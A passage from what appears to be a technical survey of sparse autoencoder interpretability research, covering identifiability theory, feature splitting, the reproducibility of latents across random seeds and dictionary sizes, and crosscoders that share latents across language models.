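The guarantee covers only a small share of features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², a dictionary of M latents is certain to recover only about √M features, up to an unknown constant. For a dictionary of 10,000 latents, that is on the order of a hundred. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share.

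A third theorem allows for nesting, in which a "dog" feature is active only when a "pet" feature is. Each parent has two children, and exactly one child is active at a time. A large enough dictionary still has a latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child, but the theorem does not fix their directions. If w₁ is the parent's direction and w₂ the child's, then for any λ

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = (f₁ + λf₂)w₁ + f₂(w₂ − λw₁)

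When λ is zero or more, both sides have the same latents active on the same inputs. The second latent detects dogs equally well in either version, but steering with w₂ − λw₁ would add "dog" while removing some "pet". So even within the theory, we can't infer the effect of steering with a latent from the fact that it detects a concept perfectly.

The theorems lead to predictions about which latents should recur across dictionary sizes and datasets. Peng and colleagues found broad support for these predictions in two models that turn whole texts into vectors, but left residual streams for later work.

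### A training method with a proof

Peng and colleagues assume that training reaches a low enough loss. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that one training method finds the features. They use the same linear model and assume that each input contains only a few features, that a feature is usually strong when present, and that feature directions are nearly at right angles. They also assume that, among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contains any given other feature is far below 1/√N.

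Any other decomposition that meets these conditions has either the same directions or finer pieces that add up to those directions. This form of identifiability therefore allows feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent.

Bias adaptation trains a sparse autoencoder without a sparsity penalty, adjusting each latent's offset until the latent fires at a chosen rate. The analysis covers a version in which the feature directions are random, the encoder and decoder share weights, the offsets stay fixed instead of being adjusted, and the latents are scaled so that they hardly influence one another during training. If the features are also about equally common and the dictionary is wide enough, with high probability every feature has a latent that lines up with it after a fixed number of steps.

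With three of 384 features active per input and each latent firing on 1% of inputs, the formula requires a width of about 384 million latents, but the corresponding simulation used 1,024. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the simplification that keeps latents from influencing one another. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, the error no longer contains that feature, so other latents can learn something else.

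### Do real activations meet the conditions?

These are sufficient conditions. If real activations break one of them, the guarantee lapses, but the features may still be recoverable.

Exact sparsity almost certainly fails. The recovery principle requires the same number of active features on every input, but a comma in a list presumably activates fewer features than a surname in a court report. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, recovery tolerates some error in the choice of K. If K is too low, however, they expect latents to become mixtures of correlated features, and they suspect this happened in Anthropic's large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The sum is not exact in practice either, since every trained autoencoder leaves some of the activation unexplained.

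The richness assumption fails by a wide margin. The first theorem requires inputs for every set of K features, and with 100,000 features and K = 64, there are more than 10²³⁰ such sets.

Co-occurrence is the most serious problem for disentanglement. If two features always appear together and their strengths rise and fall together, one latent along their sum can reconstruct both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that a sparse autoencoder does not reveal a unique set of features, because no reconstruction loss can separate such a pair without further assumptions. Whether two features are separable therefore depends on the training text as well as the model. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained on news might merge a politician with their office, while one trained on history books would keep them apart.

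Most real features overlap only part of the time, and the theories differ in what they require in that case. Chen and colleagues set the limit on co-occurrence at 1/16 for 256 features, and recovery in their simulation fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. For a million features the limit is one in a thousand, so a feature for California would have to activate on far fewer than 0.1% of the inputs about San Francisco, and ordinary text constantly exceeds that limit.

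Dorrell's conditions are much easier to meet. He studies the dictionaries that minimize reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, without assuming how the data were generated. Two features can be strongly correlated and still remain separate, provided that when one is off, the other still takes its full range of values. Dorrell found that real autoencoders satisfy such conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them as the test data become less similar to the training data. A latent that is disentangled on web text may therefore be less disentangled on other kinds of text.

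For nested features, Dorrell's conclusion conflicts with the third atomic theorem, because at his optimum no latent turns on only while another is active. The difference comes from the loss. If "pet" and "dog" are at right angles and both have strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2 with separate latents but only √2, about 1.41, with one latent along their sum. Peng and colleagues instead assume a limit on the number of active latents, which doesn't favor the combined latent as long as both separate latents fit within the limit. Whether specific latents absorb general ones may therefore depend partly on the training objective.

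In all these theories, each feature has a single direction. This fits poorly with cases such as the months of the year, whose representations form a circle. Peng and colleagues respond that features with one direction each can also produce curved shapes when their activations are correlated.

### When the encoder cannot find the code

In the atomic theory, any function may compute the code from the activations, but a standard encoder is limited to a single matrix multiplication followed by ReLU or TopK. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of this limit in an autoencoder with shared encoder and decoder weights, no offsets and no L1 penalty, assuming that the feature directions are arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons. It shows that the true directions then minimize the reconstruction loss, but the codes are often wrong because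 the encoder is too simple.

In their example of shrinking, one feature has a dimension to itself and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first. Their example of vanishing uses three directions 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier plane. True strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0. A better encoder would help only partly here, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector as the true strengths and are sparser.

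Both problems disappear when features are so sparse that almost every nonempty input contains just one feature. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the true directions are the unique optimum, as long as no two of them point partly in the same direction. They conclude that full disentanglement is "mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity". That conclusion is broader than their proof, which doesn't cover thresholds or offsets, features of the design that exist largely to suppress interference. The examples do show that correct directions are not enough.

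The proposed remedy gives more weight in the loss to the input dimensions that seem to mix fewer features. It was tested on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, by having a second model predict when each latent fires from a written description of it. The remedy raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 percentage points on average. This shows that the latents became easier to describe, but not that they came closer to the model's own features.

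### An identifiable autoencoder

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) examine only whether two training runs agree, not whether they recover the true features. If the runs disagree, at least one must be wrong. They require agreement on the codes as well as the dictionary, and prove that agreement on the dictionary does not imply agreement on the codes.

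Their construction works in two dimensions, with a dictionary containing (1, 0), (0, 1) and the unit vectors along (1, ½) and (½, 1). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two at strength 1, or of the other two at strength about 0.75. Both codes have two active latents and no reconstruction error, so a TopK autoencoder's training objective doesn't favour either. Two runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries and still activate different latents on the same text.

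They identify three causes of instability in standard autoencoders and change the design to address each:

- Latents can only be positive, so dictionaries fill up with pairs of opposite directions. The new design keeps the k entries that are largest in absolute value and lets them be negative.
- Directions that are active together may overlap too much. A new term in the loss pushes them towards right angles, but only for combinations that come up in the data, because checking every combination is infeasible.
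- The encoder is too simple to find the best code. The new encoder refines its code in five steps.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both reconstruct well, both meet this milder overlap condition, and the data are varied enough. The difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, a machine check of the proof showed that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak, and they replaced it with a stronger one.

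They tested the changes by adding them one after another. To compute the overlap score below, they matched the dictionaries from two runs, then divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in at least one. The synthetic data have 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, and DINOv2 is an image model.

| Autoencoder | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Error, Pythia-160M | Overlap, DINOv2 |
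|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 | 0.519 |
| With negative values | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 | 0.524 |
| With the loss term added | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 | 0.585 |
| With the five-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 | 0.356 |

On synthetic data, the full design is almost perfectly stable. On Pythia-160M, 40 latents are active per token, and two TopK runs share roughly 23 of them (an overlap of 0.398). Allowing negative values raises this to about 31 but makes reconstruction slightly worse. The five-step encoder reconstructs best, but its overlap falls back to about the TopK level. The strengths in its codes still agree better across runs than TopK's.

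The simple encoder isn't clearly the cause of the disagreement between runs on real activations. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a standard search algorithm, the codes from different runs agreed less. They suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, or that 4,096 latents are too few.

The four designs also show that latents can be similarly good at detecting concepts but differ in their effect when changed. On Pythia-160M, all four designs detected known concepts about equally well, with accuracies from 0.906 to 0.909. Nelson and colleagues then set selected latents to zero to remove an unwanted association from a classifier. TopK scored 0.381 and the five-step design only 0.293. They caution that zeroing may favour TopK, because when a latent can be negative, a value of zero does not clearly mean that the concept is absent.

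## Do autoencoders trained on the same model find the same features?

Autoencoders trained on the same model find many of the same features, but seldom all of them. Changing only the random seed can replace more than half of the latents in a dictionary, although the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction usually reappear. Dictionary size and training data also affect which features an autoencoder finds, and researchers disagree about what the differences mean.

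### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. (An MLP is the part of a layer that contains its neurons.) Both autoencoders were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

They then ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when each latent fires. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,072 latents, the figure was 30%. The similarities formed a high cluster and a low cluster, which makes the threshold less arbitrary than it was for GPT-2's neurons.

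When Paulo and Belrose added seven more runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight, so latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, though nine runs are little data to extrapolate from.

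Unmatched latents can still be meaningful. Latents that recurred in more runs tended to have more accurate descriptions, but some that did not recur also had good ones. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. Both runs had a latent for adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes", with a similarity of 0.97. A researcher with only the other run's dictionary would have found the adverb latent but could easily have concluded that the model has no feature for the country names.

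The overlap also depends on how the autoencoder is set up and trained. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. This fits an earlier result in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Those dictionaries used ReLU and were mostly smaller than Paulo and Belrose's.

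Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the loss. The seed determines which one training reaches. This explains why runs can differ, but it doesn't show whether the differences matter.

### Unstable latents in a reproducible subspace

When a latent does not reappear in a new dictionary, that dictionary may have lost the latent's information or may represent it with different directions. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and only the starting weights varied.

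For each latent in one run, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 8–10% reappeared in at most 5% (the paper gives slightly different counts in two places). Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable.

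They then measured how much each group matters by masking latents, or setting them to zero, before reconstructing the activations. Unstable latents fire less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the experimenters masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Masking the unstable latents still barely reduced explained variance, while masking the smaller number of stable ones reduced it much more. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token prediction when they put the masked reconstruction back into the model.

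Stable and unstable latents also seem to respond to different things. Descriptions of unstable latents were mostly about spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor" or "Div". Descriptions of stable ones were more often about phrases or grammar, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable descriptions and 11% of the stable ones.

Individual unstable latents seldom reappear in other runs, but the region they occupy does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions along which one run's unstable latents vary captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well in another.

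The classifier result is the more convincing of the two because the shared region is large. The unstable latents fill 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions fills. An equally large set of stable latents fills about 80%. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of any direction, so some overlap between runs is guaranteed.

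An artificial example shows how autoencoders can reproduce a region without reproducing its individual latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in almost every run, but a latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The spark condition from the previous section fails in the plane, so a point there has many codes that use just a few of the 20 features, and different runs can settle on different codes. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the example shows one sufficient cause of instability and does not prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

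They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found almost no stable latents across a wide range of thresholds. The stability of latents from the trained GPT-2 is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the autoencoder, and probably reflects structure the model learned in training.

These results support the idea that different runs carry much the same information, and that the latents with the largest average effects are mostly reproducible. But an unstable latent that a researcher labels or uses as a steering vector will still almost certainly have no counterpart in a retrained autoencoder. Finding a reproducible subspace also doesn't show which directions within it the model uses, or whether it uses any particular ones.

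The masking results are also averages over ordinary text, so they give little weight to rare events. A latent that fires once in a million tokens hardly affects the average loss, but someone monitoring for dangerous behaviour may need it. Rare latents are also the least reproducible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched latents between TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds. The most frequent latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their partners, while those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51.

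### Feature splitting and the size of the dictionary

Researchers choose how many latents an autoencoder's dictionary has, and this choice affects what the latents represent. For example, in Bricken and colleagues' work, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data with letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64 and base64 that encodes ordinary text. This effect, called feature splitting, suggests that a label's level of detail may come from the size of the dictionary rather than from the model.

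Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find canonical units, their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller features). They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and developed a method called stitching to compare them.

Stitching adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, so the reconstruction becomes the small autoencoder's output plus the latent's activation times its direction. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplied information that the small dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small dictionary already represented that information, and the stitched version counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can be useful only if it replaces its counterparts in the small dictionary.

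Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so cosine similarity served as a shortcut. For GPT-2, adding a latent from the larger dictionary usually reduced the smaller autoencoder's error if the latent's similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no match above this threshold among the 768 in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the latents below the threshold cut the smaller autoencoder's error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap between the two autoencoders. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete as well as less detailed.

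We would expect a dictionary of 768 latents to be incomplete, because it is no larger than the number of dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream. But Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure for each doubling of dictionary size up to 12,288 latents and found novel latents every time. Reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

Swapping reconstruction latents, by contrast, usually reduced the number of active latents. Some of the replacements resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. These seemed to be combinations of the kind that training for sparsity favours, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes.

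To break the combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-autoencoder" rebuilds each of the 49,152 directions from a set of 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active on average. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein as a sum of meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. To test whether these decompositions made sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 latents.

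This is good evidence that the Einstein direction shares components with other directions. It is weaker evidence that the direction consists only of shared components, because the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining variance could include a component specific to Einstein. A model that can produce facts specific to Einstein needs some way to distinguish him from other famous German scientists.

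Standard training may also devote many latents in large dictionaries to distinctions that hardly affect the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. For the same loss in prediction quality, their autoencoder needed about 28 active latents per token, while a standard one needed 69. The directions in the standard dictionary were also more tightly clustered, which Braun and colleagues interpret as a sign of more splitting.

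Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and advised researchers to try several sizes for each task. When they used single latents to detect known properties of a text, such as its language, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on a test of whether removing the latents for one concept left other concepts unaffected.

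### Evidence that some latents persist

Peng and colleagues interpret the effect of dictionary size differently. If their recovery principle is right, a latent may split at some sizes, but the most common features in a small dictionary should still appear in larger ones.

To test this, they trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They checked what share of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries, again with a similarity threshold of 0.7. The share was 72.6% for the model from Google's Gemini family and 69.4% for the one based on Llama. When they compared firing patterns instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

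This is compatible with Leask and colleagues' finding of novel latents, because a small dictionary can be mostly reproducible and still be very incomplete. About 2,900 latents persisted, which is most of the small dictionary but only about 2% of the largest one.

Peng and colleagues also varied the training data, using five collections of text and dictionaries of 16,384 latents. One collection consisted of datasets built from Wikipedia, and another left those datasets out. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match, depending on which two collections were compared. Similar data alone do not explain these matches, because principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, had matches for at most 15% of its directions and typically for about 1%. Latents for features that were common in both collections were more likely to match. Even in the best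 pair, however, about four in ten latents had no match, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse labels from web text on customer chats. The change of data may not explain all the mismatches, since different seeds also produce them.

Most surprisingly, the theory predicts that after a broad feature splits and its parent latent is lost, the parent should eventually return alongside its children as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues found examples among latents for the first letters of a word. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" fired on inputs with each two-letter prefix.

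| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had its own latent, and the general latent usually did not fire on those inputs. At 131,072 latents, the specific latents remained, but the general latent fired on nearly everything again.

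Their explanation is that the features an autoencoder learns depend on how many latents it has. Suppose the model has a feature for pets, one for dogs and one for cats. An autoencoder with one latent does best if that latent fires on any pet. With two, it does best with one for pet plus dog and one for pet plus cat, so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can represent each feature separately.

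A limit on the number of active latents can have the same effect, because combined latents also reduce the number of latents that need to be active. The smaller dictionaries allowed 32 or 64 active latents per text, and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit for the smaller dictionaries to 128, the dip in the parent latent disappeared. Feature splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. If so, adding latents without raising the limit would not fix it.

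The two teams also split latents in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues split an "Einstein" latent from a large dictionary into broad parts that resemble the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues split a "transform" latent from a dictionary of 4,096 into narrower latents from a dictionary of 131,072, including ones for the Transformers films, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. Both are mathematically possible, so writing one direction as a sum of others does not show which of them is basic. Peng and colleagues use the largest dictionary as a proxy for the true atoms, which assumes that its latents are not themselves combinations. Their evidence that common latents persist across dictionary sizes is stronger because it doesn't need this assumption.

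It is still uncertain how far these results apply to language models. A language model's residual stream has a vector at every token rather than one for the whole text, and it also carries information for predicting the next word, so the persistence figures may be higher or lower there.

### Why the percentages differ

The headline figures range from 30% to 94%, but they do not all measure the same thing.

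| Comparison | Model | Latents | Test of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, seeds | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, seeds | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | As above | 30% |
| Leask and colleagues, equal sizes | GPT-2, residual stream | Several sizes | Decoder similarity above 0.7 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, seeds | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder similarity at least 0.7 | 75% |
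| Song and colleagues, seeds | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average similarity of matched pairs | 0.80 |
| Peng and colleagues, sizes | Two embedding models | 4,096 and larger | Decoder similarity at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries | About 70% |

The 0.80 from Song and colleagues is an average cosine similarity, so it does not mean that 80% of latents recurred. An average can also hide how many latents match almost perfectly and how many don't match at all.

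The share of features that match depends on the similarity threshold. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, two features are about 45 degrees apart, so a pair that barely passes has only half of its squared length in common. Many pairs are much closer, but a researcher who wants to reuse a steering vector should check the actual similarity. The threshold also does not transfer between models. Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 on Gemma 2 2B because, at roughly that similarity, adding a latent to the smaller dictionary stopped helping.

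Sparsity and activation function probably explain much of the difference between the two GPT-2 results. The 94% comes from autoencoders with an L1 penalty and the 75% from TopK autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two designs directly and also found L1 much more stable. TopK became less stable as they raised the number of active latents.

The effects of the model and the dictionary size are harder to separate. Paulo and Belrose's two results come from models that differ in both, so the drop from 42% to 30% could come from either or both. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the dictionary size within each model and found no general rule. Quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 8% to 5% at layer 7 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The share also varied by layer. With 16,384 latents, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2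 and 3% at layer 10.

These figures count every latent equally, however often it fires. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, about half of the latents were stable and up to 10% were unstable. Multiplying these shares by the firing rates gives about 35 stable latents and 3 unstable ones among the 64 active on a typical token, with the rest in between. The reproducible share of an activation therefore appears larger than the reproducible share of the dictionary, which is the relevant measure when searching for a rare concept rather than reconstructing activations.

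### Making autoencoders agree

Training for longer reduces the share of unstable features, but the gains level off. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share settled at about 8%. Changing the autoencoder's design can reduce it further, but usually involves a trade-off. The table gives their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2.

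| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several values of k. The L1 design is by far the most stable but leaves the most variance unexplained. JumpReLU comes closest to avoiding this trade-off, since its share of unstable latents is a third of TopK's and it explains nearly as much variance. Training a dictionary to preserve the model's output does not by itself ensure stability, as Braun and colleagues report that the latents of their purely end-to-end design are not robust across seeds.

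Pooling uses agreement between runs instead of trying to improve each run. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They used these to initialise a new autoencoder, which they trained on only about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as a standard autoencoder and contained few unstable latents. The method needed only a modest number of runs, but even that multiplies the compute required for training.

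The pooled dictionary was slightly better than a standard one at detecting known concepts with a single latent (0.673 compared with 0.656). It was slightly worse on the test of whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts alone (0.090 compared with 0.107, where higher is better). Both differences are small, and they give no reason to think reproducible latents are better disentangled. Some of the selected latents also became less reproducible during the brief training. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction, so a dictionary chosen for stability may omit something useful.

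Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, restrict the dictionary by tying each decoder direction to reference points derived from the training data, so the starting weights have less influence on the result. Fel and colleagues tested the method on vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction. One unsuccessful attempt does not rule the method out for language models, but its benefits there are still unproven.

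Song and colleagues argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely. They propose reporting the average similarity of matched latents across runs alongside reconstruction error and sparsity, ideally broken down by how often the latents fire. Their reply to those who regard a dictionary as just one useful decomposition is that stable parts make it more useful, because other researchers can then check and reuse the labels. Results about circuits built from latents are also hard to replicate if the latents change with every run.

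A standard measure would at least make disagreements easier to resolve. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent designs on Pythia-160M, but Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than the L1 design, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues tuned each design for the highest consistency, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs at similar sparsity. Another is that Song and colleagues' L1 dictionary contained many rarely active latents, which lowered its average consistency.

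Two autoencoders can have a low similarity score even when both have found the true features. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, the data contained 80 features and each autoencoder had 160 latents. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two runs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. The runs had found nearly the same features but used their extra latents differently.

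A high score can also mislead, because every run minimises the same loss and can make the same mistake. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty could, in every run, learn the merged latents that Dorrell predicts for nested features, and their consistency score would still be high.

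## Do different language models share features?

Different language models share many features, in that their autoencoders have latents that fire on similar text and fit similar descriptions. The proportion is harder to establish because it depends on how researchers pair the latents. Separately trained autoencoders match only partly. Autoencoders trained jointly on several models match much better, but their training objective favors matching.

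### Matching latents after training

In an early comparison from 2023, Bricken and colleagues paired the latents of two one-layer models by how strongly their activations correlated, and found pairs that fired on the same concepts. In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues compared two different architectures, a transformer and Mamba. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text instead of accessing earlier tokens directly. Ognev and colleagues point out that matching by correlation requires models with the same tokenizer and pairs only a minority of latents.

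Lan and colleagues asked whether the matched latents are also arranged in similar ways. In one case, they compared layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents each. They ran both models on 22,500 tokens of web text, applied the correlation matching and keyword filters described earlier, and removed pairs in which several latents shared a partner. Across their main comparisons, 10% to 30% of pairs remained, typically about 20%.

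For the surviving Gemma pairs, SVCCA, which looks for weighted sums of coordinates that correlate across the two dictionaries, gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same latents. This suggests that a fitted linear map could line up many of the directions. RSA, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195, compared with about 0.0004 for random pairings. Although this is also far above chance, the ranking of distances in one model accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other's ranking (0.195²), so the two arrangements are far from being rotated copies of each other.

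Because of the filters, these scores describe only latents that already fire on the same words. The other four-fifths of the latents may have no counterpart or may have been paired badly. Lan and colleagues claim only that the dictionaries contain similar subspaces, and that they also differ. The sample is also small. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice in 22,500 tokens, too few times for a reliable correlation.

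Agreement also varied by layer and by subject. Middle layers matched best, and the first layer of each model never matched better than chance. Between two Pythia models, a group of 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 when the pairing was shuffled. Between two generations of Gemma, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 when shuffled, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some sets of pairs had similar firing patterns but different arrangements, with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

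Some of the mismatch must come from the autoencoders, since even two trained on the same model disagree. Ognev and colleagues trained autoencoders on four models from different families and matched each latent with its best-correlated partner in another model, allowing several latents to share a partner. The median correlation was 0.45. As a control, they did the same with two autoencoders trained on a single model from different seeds, and the median was 0.77. The second figure comes from only one pair of runs, but it suggests that seed dependence explains only part of the gap between models.

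### Training one dictionary for several models

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one set of latents for several models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in 2024. For two models, A and B, reading the same text, it computes

z = σ(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A z + c_A, x̂_B = D_B z + c_B

Each latent has a single activation, computed from both models, and two decoder vectors, one in each model's space. If a latent's vector for B is near zero, the latent helps reconstruct only A's activations, and researchers usually call it specific to A.

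The models don't need to have the same tokenizer. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) align the two token sequences by widening a window in each until both windows contain the same text. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", this method aligns the single token with the pair.

Thasarathan and colleagues developed universal sparse autoencoders for vision models in 2025. For each training batch, the encoder of one randomly chosen model turns that model's activations into a code, and every model's decoder learns to reconstruct its own model's activations from that code. A trained universal autoencoder can therefore run on one model alone, whereas a crosscoder takes input from all of them.

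SharedSAE, the design by Ognev and colleagues, combines parts of both. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and training proceeds as follows:

1. Each encoder computes activations for all 32,768 latents.
2. Half of the time, the method scales the models' activations to equal length, adds them up and keeps the 128 largest latents. Otherwise, it keeps the 128 largest from one randomly chosen model. All models use the selected latents, but each keeps its own activation strengths.
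3. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations. It also reconstructs them from every other model's latents, after a rescaling, and the loss counts both errors.

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, each with between one and two billion parameters. With latents selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average. Dedicated autoencoders, one per model, explained 83.1%, so SharedSAE retained 96.6% of their explained variance. Putting its reconstructions back into the models also preserved next-token prediction almost as well as using the dedicated autoencoders' reconstructions.

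These figures show that sharing a dictionary reduces reconstruction quality only slightly, but they are not evidence that its latents mean the same thing in each model. SharedSAE has as many parameters as four dedicated autoencoders, and latent 8319 has a separate direction in every model, so the models share only the latent's number. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that one model's latents reconstruct another's activations. Each model still reconstructed its own activations almost as well, at 94.3% of the dedicated level instead of 94.5%, but the variance explained when reconstructing from another model's latents fell from 0.602 to 0.042. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct every model's activations well even if its latents do not correspond across models.

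### How much of the sharing does training create?

Joint selection makes latents fire together by construction, so Ognev and colleagues repeated their measurements, selecting latents separately for each model. The table gives the median correlation of a latent's activations across models. SPARC, an earlier shared design, always selects latents jointly during training.

| Dictionary | Explained variance, separate selection | Correlation, joint selection | Correlation, separate selection |
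|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated autoencoders, matched afterwards | 0.831 | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
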